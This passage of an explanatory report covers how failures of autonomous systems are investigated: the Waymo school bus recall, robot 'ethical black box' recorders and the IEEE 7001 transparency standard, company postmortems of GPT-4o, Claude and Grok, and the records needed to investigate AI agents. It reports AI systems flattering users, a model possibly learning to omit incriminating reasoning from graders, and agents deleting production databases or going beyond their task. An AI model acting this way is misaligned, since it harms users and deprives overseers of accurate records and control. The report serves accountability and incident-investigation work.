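An analyst could use these records to tell a perception error from a bad prediction or a human mistake. Making that distinction took the NTSB months in Tempe. Waymo could be fined up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million, if it did not answer fully.

The school district and Waymo are both parties to the NTSB investigation. Unlike the usual parties, the district neither built nor operated the failed system, and it represents people the failure endangered. It also owns the bus cameras, so investigators have a record that does not depend on Waymo. Talk 1370 reported that the NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

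### Testing the fix against later incidents

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also try to find out what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

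Neither statement settles whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. If NHTSA's count covers most of that year, the incident rate could have fallen sharply even if a small majority of incidents came after the update. Waymo's reply, in contrast, could make the fix look more effective than it was. A car gets a citation only where someone records the violation and the authorities act on it, and few places look for violations as closely as Austin does. Schools were also closed for much of the summer.

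A fair test of the update would compare violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after it. In its December 2025 request, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for every car, so it may be able to make this comparison. Outsiders can't make it, because the agency's public notice of the request marks even the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny.

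The cause of each later incident matters as much as the rate. Waymo based its update on the hypothesis that cars passed school buses because the software gave too much weight to keeping out of other vehicles' way. If the logs show that cars still drove on for this reason, the correction failed. If they show that remote workers made mistakes or that the cars didn't detect stop arms, the correction may have worked as intended, but the recall was too narrow. In either case, the later incidents refute the broader claim that the update had solved the school-bus problem.

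Waymo may have a similar problem with road closures. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars that could drive past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In late November it recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because some had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The two faults could have separate causes, but NHTSA should check whether the first remedy was again too narrow.

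Regulators could make such checks routine. When a company files a software recall, they could require it to state what rate of further incidents per encounter would show that the remedy had failed, and to report the actual rate every month. Austin had evidence that Waymo's fix was inadequate within weeks after Waymo completed it. NHTSA was asking Waymo by December 2025 whether the recall was sufficient, according to CBT News, but took another 11 months to open a formal query.

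## Robots designed to be investigated: the ethical black box, staged accidents and a transparency standard

In the crashes described so far, investigators depended on whatever the cars and aircraft happened to record. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and the University of Oxford have asked in advance what a robot should record. They concentrate on social robots, such as care robots and robot toys, which share rooms with untrained people instead of working behind safety fences. In 2017 Alan Winfield of Bristol and Marina Jirotka of Oxford proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight data recorder. They call it ethical because they think it is irresponsible to put a social robot into use without one.

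### What the recorder stores

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a first draft of an open specification for the recorder, which anyone may use for free. The recorder receives data from the robot's sensors, motors and decision-making software but sends nothing back, so it can't affect what the robot does.

The recorder writes its records as labelled lines of plain text. One record identifies the robot, its maker and a person to contact. Another is an index, with the number of records in memory and the dates of the oldest and newest. Each of the others describes the robot at one moment. By default, the recorder saves motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten seconds. It saves a user's commands whenever they occur.

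The draft sets no storage period. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest snapshots. At the default rates it writes six snapshots every ten seconds, so the 400 records in the draft's sample index would cover about 11 minutes. Covering a full day would take about 52,000 records.

The invented snapshot below follows the draft's format but omits the line that gives the record's length. It comes from a care robot that has just driven into a man's walking frame.

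| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `RD` | This is a snapshot ("robot data") |
| `ebbD 2026:03:14` | The date |
| `ebbT 14:07:32:000` | The time on the recorder's clock |
| `botT 14:05:30:000` | The time on the robot's own clock, which is about two minutes slow |
| `actD 001:+0180.00` | The software told wheel 1 to turn 180 degrees |
| `actV 001:+0042.00` | The wheel turned only 42 degrees |
| `irSe 03:230` | Infrared sensor 3, at the front, gave a high reading, which on this robot means that something is close |
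| `decC 0007:path clear` | The software chose action 7, "drive forward", because it judged the path clear |
| `wifi 1:80` | The robot had a good wireless connection |
| `chkS 5D1E07B4` | A checksum, computed from the rest of the record, which reveals accidental damage to the data |

An investigator would first correct for the slow clock. Otherwise a phone call at 14:06:30 would seem to come after the collision, when it came before. The two wheel lines suggest that something blocked the wheel. The sensor had registered an obstacle, yet the software classified the path as clear, so the fault probably lies in how the software handled the reading. The snapshot doesn't show why the software classified the path this way. The investigator would also have to check earlier snapshots to see whether the sensor reacted before the collision, though a robot moving at half a metre per second covers a metre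 between snapshots.

The draft makes every sensor, motor and decision line optional, so a maker could comply with it and record almost nothing useful. The maker also chooses the decision codes, which an investigator can't interpret without the maker's list. The checksum doesn't protect against tampering, because anyone who alters a record can compute a new checksum. The two-second interval suits slow indoor robots, but it would have recorded only two or three moments of the 5.6 seconds in which Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg. The researchers expect cars to have a separate standard.

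### An investigation on paper

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues worked through an invented accident in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) before staging any. Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard and falls. The robot should call for help but doesn't, and a neighbour eventually finds her.

The imagined investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic, the cleaner and the manager of the housing complex, and read 24 hours of recorder data. The data show that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's wireless hub and that its navigation sensors were giving bad readings. The cleaner explains that she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week, as the complex requires. The disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the sensors. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem.

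The investigators then use why-because analysis, drawing a graph of causes and testing each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The graph separates two accidents: Rose's fall, which the robot did not cause, and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, which would not have worked anyway because it also relied on the hub. The first recommendation is therefore a backup connection through the mobile phone network.

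The case shows why investigators need both recorder data and witness accounts, since the recorder recorded nothing about the disinfectant and no witness knew about the lost connections. But the researchers invented the evidence along with the accident, so the case can't show that the method would work on a real one.

### The staged accidents

RoboTIPS, a research project that began in 2019, set out to test the recorder and the method with real robots and volunteers. The pandemic closed the laboratory, so the team started online. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes video calls in which 22 people with no degree in robotics or medicine each played the neighbour who finds Rose. A researcher narrated the scene, showed drawings and asked each participant what they would do, then questioned them as a witness. Nobody showed signs of distress, but the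 researchers doubted that participants were immersed enough to react as they would in real life.

In April 2022 the team ran a pilot of the same scenario with a Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. Five colleagues played the victim and the witnesses, and only the victim knew the whole plot. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) reports that two Oxford researchers who knew nothing of the scenario correctly worked out the robot's role from the recorder and some unreliable testimony. He withheld the details so that other volunteers could investigate the same accident. According to RoboTIPS, investigators at the full event that July also reached the correct conclusion.

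In the second scenario, run in June 2023, a girl had become addicted to her toy robot dog, and a software virus then changed the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, partly because it did not want to act out psychological harm to a child. The investigators again identified the cause of the robot's misbehaviour.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller account of the third accident, which the team staged in February 2024. In the scenario, Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered suit that helps his arms lift heavy boxes. He quarrels with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and carries on alone, until a box falls on his face and knocks him out. Students played most of the roles, and a Bristol roboticist played the suit maker's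 expert.

Carl Macrae, whose study of the Tempe crash appears above, led the investigation. He and a colleague arrived after the accident, inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the recorder's data.

| Question | Testimony | Recorder | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said yes, and Paul said no | The suit's arms did not move at the time, but data from its muscle sensors was missing | Unresolved, though Paul may not have pushed him |
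| Why did the box fall? | Paul said the suit stopped responding; his manager thought he was upset and made a wrong movement | Every value dropped to zero | The suit lost power (high confidence) |

The second finding was correct, because the organisers had disconnected the power. The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of this, yet it later recommends that the recorder regularly log a "heartbeat" to show that the robot is on. Without one, a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. Paul's testimony and the paramedic's difficulty in moving the stiff suit also suggested a power failure, but the recorder's data alone did not justify such high confidence.

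The missing muscle data came from a real, unplanned fault on the day. It led the investigators to recommend an alarm for failed muscle sensors. Their other three recommendations were a design that doesn't freeze under load when the power fails, a minimum distance between the wearer and co-workers, and a rule that workers must stop when a manager tells them to.

The investigators found the log hard to interpret. They wanted an exoskeleton expert on the team and software that could plot or replay the log. In hindsight, they would have read it before the interviews to ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading, because it records only part of what happened.

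These exercises had limits. Two people investigated each accident in a day. Macrae had helped to write the method being tested and, according to *New paper* (Winfield, 2024), led all three investigations. A stronger test would give one team only the testimony and another team both the testimony and the recorder data, then compare their findings.

The role play also did not test the main difficulty in the Tesla and Cruise cases, which was getting a company under threat to hand over its data. The suit's makers helped plan the accident, the investigators got the data immediately, and no witness risked losing a job or a lawsuit. The exercises therefore suggest only that outsiders can use such a recorder once they have its data.

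The University of York's *Autonomous incidents* describes plans for a similar exercise in which a hospital AI system that screens medical images misses diagnoses in several patients. The project team is developing the scenario with the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England. The team intends to identify the warning signs hospitals should report, work out what data each organisation needs, and simulate the response at every level of the health system. It has reported on building the scenario but not yet on a simulated investigation.

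A missed tumour would probably be harder to investigate than a fall or a collision. It may come to light years later, after a recorder that overwrites old data has lost the evidence, and the error may become clear only when someone compares many patients. The hospital would have to keep the images, the system's outputs and the software version for years.

### Grading a robot's transparency

The *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (IEEE 7001-2021), from the international engineering association IEEE (2022), gives designers a way to measure how well people can find out what a system did and why. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft standard and defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that is meaningful to the recipient.

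The standard grades a system separately for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. For accident investigators, the draft's levels for robots are roughly these:

| Level | What the robot must have |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident and can play them back |
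| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A log in an existing open or industry format that also includes the robot's main decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools from the designers that help investigators to visualise the log |

Each level includes the ones below it. The exoskeleton investigators wanted a way to plot and replay the data, which amounts to asking for level 5.

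The paper grades a fictional teddy bear, RoboTED, which has cameras for eyes and talks to children through an online chatbot.

| Group | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 | Parents get a manual, and there is an interactive online guide |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | The bear meets a European toy safety standard, and certifiers can see how the maker tested it |
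| Accident investigators | 2 | The bear keeps a time-stamped log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | They can obtain an assessment of the toy's ethical risks |

The grade for investigators assumes that the maker has added a recorder, as the risk assessment recommended. Even then, level 2 looks too low for this toy, because several of its main hazards are psychological, such as a child coming to believe that the bear loves her. An investigator would want to know why the chatbot encouraged that belief. Finding out would require at least level 4 and probably the chatbot provider's own records.

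A system can comply with the standard by reaching level 1 for a single group, so a claim of compliance means very little by itself. Winfield and his co-authors therefore want makers to state the level for every group.

The scale for investigators also measures what data a robot stores but not who can obtain it. The Tesla in Key Largo would probably have reached level 2 because it kept video and detailed logs, yet the victims spent years trying to get the data. The standard has no separate group for injured people, so they would have to rely on investigators or lawyers.

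### Insurers and courts instead of a mandate

When RoboTIPS began, Winfield wanted the law to require recorders, according to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* In 2021 he and Jirotka co-wrote *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* with Falco, Shneiderman and others, including Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman. The paper proposes relying more on markets and courts. It suggests that independent auditors check whether the company assessed the risks before using a system, whether the system keeps an audit trail detailed enough to explain failures and near misses, and whether it follows local rules.

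Insurers need to know who should pay after an accident, so they could refuse to cover a system that keeps no logs. For example, a garage might disturb a self-driving car's sensors while repairing a tyre, and the car might then crash. Without a record of what changed and when, the insurers of the garage and the carmaker could argue indefinitely. Courts could make audits part of the care that a company owes the public, so a company without one would be more likely to lose a lawsuit. Regulators could also require audits, but the group preferred incentives such as tax breaks while regulators were still learning about the risks.

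This approach could work sooner than legislation and in many industries at once. But an insurer needs only enough evidence to settle a claim, and has little reason to publish what it learns. Financial auditing, the group's model, also depended heavily on a mandate. American companies adopted common accounting rules after the financial regulator required listed companies to do so, within 18 months. The group did want one mandate, to publish anonymised incident data, which would go further than aviation does.

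Auditors may also go easy on the companies that choose them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a conflict of interest and proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. That requirement would also need a law. Insurers can probably strengthen a legal duty to keep records, but they are unlikely to replace it.

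### Privacy, cost and missing reasons

A care robot's recorder may hold pictures and sound from someone's bedroom. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed privacy among the open questions about the ethical black box, along with what to record, how often and for how long. The 2022 draft covers only the data and their format, not who may read them. Overwriting old recordings protects privacy to some extent but destroys evidence, and Rose's investigators needed a full day of data to see that the connection had failed repeatedly. A reasonable compromise would be to keep recordings inside the robot and preserve them only after an incident. The law would also have to restrict their use, as aviation rules do for cockpit voice recordings, or relatives and insurers could monitor the person in the robot's care through them.

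Cost is a weaker objection. A day of camera pictures at the image size in the draft's example takes up about 2.7 gigabytes, or roughly twice that in the draft's text encoding, and would fit on a cheap memory card. Developers also want detailed logs for their own use. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording all the data from each run, preferably without losing sensor detail, and having software to replay it in three dimensions. For such developers, the extra cost is mainly in converting the logs to a common format and explaining them to outsiders.

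Reasons are much harder to record, because a neural network has no written rule to log. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) points out that common explanation tools deal with one prediction at a time and can't reconstruct the series of decisions that led to an incident. It proposes recording why the robot chose each action over the alternatives. That would give investigators more to test, but the stored explanation could still be wrong. Some of the people drafting the IEEE standard also worried that a system's interpretation of its own behaviour could introduce errors.

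Investigators could rely less on such explanations if they could rerun the software on the same inputs. The ethical black box would rarely allow this, because the draft makes the robot's version number optional and one image every ten seconds is far too few to recreate what the robot saw. For robots that use machine learning, saving the exact software version and the complete sensor data from the minute or so around an incident would probably be more useful.

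### Adoption by 2026

Few companies seem to have adopted any of this. The project's news page, last updated in March 2025, mentions no manufacturer that has built the recorder into a product. Tribonix lent its exoskeleton for the staged accident, but the researchers developed the recorder for it themselves. The IEEE 7001 standard is finished, but compliance is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes business advisers urging companies to adopt audit-trail standards in case insurers back away from AI.

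The idea has had more influence on research. *AUDITA* (2026) presents a record for groups of AI agents as a successor to the ethical black box that also attributes responsibility for harm. But *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* still opens with a worker colliding with a warehouse robot that stopped unexpectedly, and investigators unable to find out why.

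## Faulty chatbot updates investigated by their own makers

A chatbot's maker already holds a fuller record than any robot's recorder would keep, including the conversations on its servers, the training data, the test results and its staff's messages about each release. After a faulty update, outsiders normally have no right to see any of this, so the company investigates itself and decides what to publish. These postmortems are the most common kind of AI investigation. Two from 2025, by OpenAI and Anthropic, are detailed enough to show how much an outsider can learn from one.

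### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy. It becomes dangerous when the user is angry, deluded or about to do something rash.

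By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combined changes it had tested separately, including better use of memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

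An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a tenth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.54. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

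The update passed OpenAI's tests because none of those required before launch measured sycophancy. The results of the ability and behaviour tests were generally good, and the safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with other users'. The users who tried it liked it, perhaps because people enjoy being flattered. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and launched the update. It later admitted that this was a mistake.

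### OpenAI's two accounts and a check on them

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The post blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the tests or the testers. The independent developer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". Three days later OpenAI published the longer account, which covered the timeline, the overruled doubts and the suspected interaction between training changes. Willison compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

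Meanwhile, MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* had pointed readers to a collection of users' examples and to a change in the system prompt that might have caused the problem. Outsiders could see the prompt, but OpenAI traced the problem to training, which they couldn't examine.

The New York Times reporters could partly check OpenAI's account because they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had written that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. Both statements could be true if the testers' formal notes used other words. An investigator with access to the channel could probably resolve the question quickly.

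Four employees also said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily if they had the flattering version. OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things it measures in such tests, but did not mention this result.

The most serious gap concerns the version that OpenAI restored. The company described it as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the restored version, from late March. OpenAI kept it partly to avoid losing gains in mathematics and coding. If the March version also flattered users, a reward signal added in April cannot fully explain the problem. The problem had probably been growing since before the one bad launch that OpenAI investigated.

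### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began complaining that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, traced the complaints to faults in the systems that run the models, rather than in training.

| Fault | What went wrong | Dates | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August until a fix on 4 September, which took longer to reach some platforms | 0.8 per cent at first, 16 per cent in the worst hour |
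| Corrupted output | A wrong setting occasionally favoured very unlikely words, such as Thai in an English answer | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Compiler fault | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next word | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for one model and 12 September for another | Not published |

The misrouting got worse on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. Once one message had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too, so a few people had a much worse experience than average. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. In an earlier status notice, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic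 had said that the fault affected "a small percentage" of requests, with the impact increasing from 29 August.

The compiler fault was the hardest to find. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and choosing at random among the most likely. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these candidates. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the bug. In late August, Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running.

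Anthropic's tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis because they restrict when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The engineers knew that users were unhappy but often could not see the prompts and answers they needed to reproduce a fault. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. On that schedule, conversations from 5 August would have expired at about the time of the first fix.

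Privacy is a good reason to stop staff from browsing conversations, many of which are intimate. But a company can find some faults without reading them. A program could count how often Thai characters appear in answers to English questions and report only the total. Anthropic has since started testing for unexpected characters before it releases changes. For subtler faults, a company can ask affected users for permission to read their conversations, and users could give the same permission to a third-party investigator.

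### Grok's explanations and what outsiders could check

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published much shorter explanations when its chatbot Grok misbehaved on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Someone deleted many of the replies within hours, and xAI ignored reporters for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI then blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, as Newsday (2025) reported. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI named no one and did not publish the wording of the change.

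The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had blamed the same kind of change for an incident in February. Even if both accounts are true, neither explains why an employee could still bypass the review in May, which is the question a safety investigator would have started with.

xAI did promise to publish Grok's system prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This proved useful in July, when Grok praised Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, could point to a public instruction, added days earlier, that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed outdated code that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The public instruction doesn't prove what caused the posts, but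 it gave outsiders something to compare with the company's explanation.

| Case | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answers that users saved, the changed system prompt, and roughly when the behaviour began and ended | The test results, the testers' doubts and the effect of each training change |
| Claude | Visible errors, the dates of public status notices and, for specialists with the right chips, perhaps the compiler fault | The shares of requests affected, whether there were other faults, and Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers quality to cope with demand |
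| Grok | Replies that people saved or reporters reproduced, and the prompts xAI later published | Who changed the prompt in May and why, and whether old code caused the July posts |

Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows when the company announced each finding, so readers can check that part of its timeline. Customers could also send Claude the same test questions every day and keep the answers. Like footage from the cameras on Austin's school buses, these answers would be a record that the company does not control. Customers could use them to show that quality had dropped, but not why.

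### When a company can be trusted to investigate itself

Self-investigation is fast. OpenAI published its full account a week after it finished releasing the update, whereas official accident reports often take more than a year. Company engineers also know the system and can search records that nobody else holds. After a later model release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure that outsiders could not have produced and cannot check.

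A company also has a strong motive to find some faults. Garbled answers drive away paying customers, so Anthropic's interests largely matched its users'. But sycophancy can increase use, which gives a company seeking more users less reason to ask whether it is doing harm. In October 2025, after OpenAI had released a less flattering model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

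The greatest weakness of OpenAI's investigation is probably its scope. OpenAI examined why it had launched the update but did not report whether the update had hurt anyone. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases were not limited to the April update, and a conversation during a crisis does not prove that the chatbot caused it. But an investigation that began with the users would have had to examine these cases.

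Lawsuits make it risky for companies to be candid. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and a claimant's lawyer would read any admission closely. Company postmortems lack the legal protection that NTSB reports have in such suits. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage full reporting. They also find that companies' internal analyses follow no common standard and that no outside party validates them. No one checks whether companies carry out the remedies they promise, either.

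### More detail by late 2026, with gaps

The fullest postmortems have become more precise about causes. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another series of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude reasoned by default, to shorten waiting times.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful.
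- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions.

Anthropic published the exact instruction and the software versions that contained the fixes. Its engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and in one test the word limits reduced performance by 3 per cent. OpenAI had reported no comparable experiment on its sycophantic update.

But Anthropic did not say what share of users the three changes had affected. It had promised more sensitive tests after the 2025 faults, yet its tests again failed to reproduce the problems at first. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised the company for taking seven weeks to explain the problems. Some users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they felt "gaslit", and one doubted that Anthropic had found every fault.

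OpenAI's most thorough postmortem of that spring, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), investigated why its models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. It traced this harmless habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times that of all other responses. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined, the signal favoured answers containing the creatures. OpenAI also showed that the habit was spreading to answers without the Nerdy prompt. This evidence is much stronger than OpenAI's 2025 statement that several changes "may have played a part". It is also easier for a company to be frank about a fault that is unlikely to lead to lawsuits.

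Short notices remain common at the start of an incident. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed the affected services but gave no cause when it was opened on 27 October.

Companies have begun to allow outside review, but on their own terms. In spring 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during training, it had accidentally let automated graders see some models' chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. A model trained this way might learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI concluded that the effect was probably small and showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed, and OpenAI added facts in response to the most important questions. But it withheld the scale of the training, which the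 reviewer considered the most important missing fact, as commercially sensitive. The reviewer concluded that OpenAI's evidence would not convince a reader who suspected selective reporting.

That summer OpenAI went further and had outside advisers help validate its findings about AI agents that had broken into another company's systems. But Redwood Research, which took part in a separate investigation, did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

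## The records needed to investigate an AI agent

An AI agent can be harder to investigate than a chatbot because it acts on other people's systems, which spreads the evidence among several organisations. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. According to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the data with a single request to PocketOS's infrastructure provider, Railway. An investigator would probably have needed records from PocketOS, Cursor's developer, Anthropic and Railway.

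Ezell and colleagues propose a list of records that developers and operators of agents should keep, organised by the kinds of cause each record can help identify.

### Three kinds of cause

System factors come from how a company built and configured the agent. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its user and tools. These factors stay the same from one use to the next, so one fault in them can cause many incidents.

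Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent, such as a vague request, permissions the agent doesn't need, or a web page containing hidden instructions from an attacker.

Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent did. The agent may overlook or misunderstand an input, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly. Ezell and colleagues adapted this category from research on human error but don't assume that agents think like people. In their model, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the harm.

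A July 2026 case in the AI Incident Database shows why the distinction matters. Software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had emptied a table in his live database after he asked it for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up command, but the address of the "test" database pointed to the live one. That address was a contextual factor. The agent made an observation error if it never checked which database the address pointed to, or an error of understanding if it checked but did not recognise the live database. Scaffolding that allowed such a command without confirmation would be a system factor. Correcting the address would protect only Lemos, whereas changing the scaffolding could protect every user.

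### What to report and what to keep

Complete records of an agent's work can contain passwords, private messages and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what belongs in every incident report from what companies should keep for investigators who ask.

| Evidence | In every report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | Every input and output of the model and the scaffolding, including reasoning text, with times and session identifiers |
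| System documentation and access | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and settings that aren't sensitive | Training details, test results and a log of changes; in severe cases, the scaffolding code and access to the model itself |
| Tool information | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, and what it collects about the user | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after |

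Activity logs can help to identify all three kinds of cause. Tool information mainly bears on context, and change logs on the system.

Public documentation has been a poor substitute for these records. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) examined 54 systems involved in incidents between January 2022 and March 2024. The researchers could not identify the underlying model in 29 of the systems. For the other 25, companies had disclosed an average of two of ten kinds of information about the training data, and for nine of those they had disclosed none. The researchers searched only public sources, so the companies may have held much more information than the study found.

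Ezell and colleagues want companies to store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. They also suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. But some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. These agreements protect confidential work but could leave investigators with only the customer's own records after an incident. Companies could require these customers to keep their own logs if their agents can delete data or make payments.

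### The agent that made a computer unusable

Ezell and colleagues mention one incident that is unusually well documented. In September 2024 Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, was using a small program that let Claude run commands on his laptop. He asked Claude to connect to another computer on his network, and later published the agent's log as *agent_log.txt* (bshlgrs, 2024).

The agent connected to the right computer, his desktop, within about three minutes of starting to scan the network. That completed the task, but the agent went on to check the disk space, run a test program, read the system logs and look for software updates.

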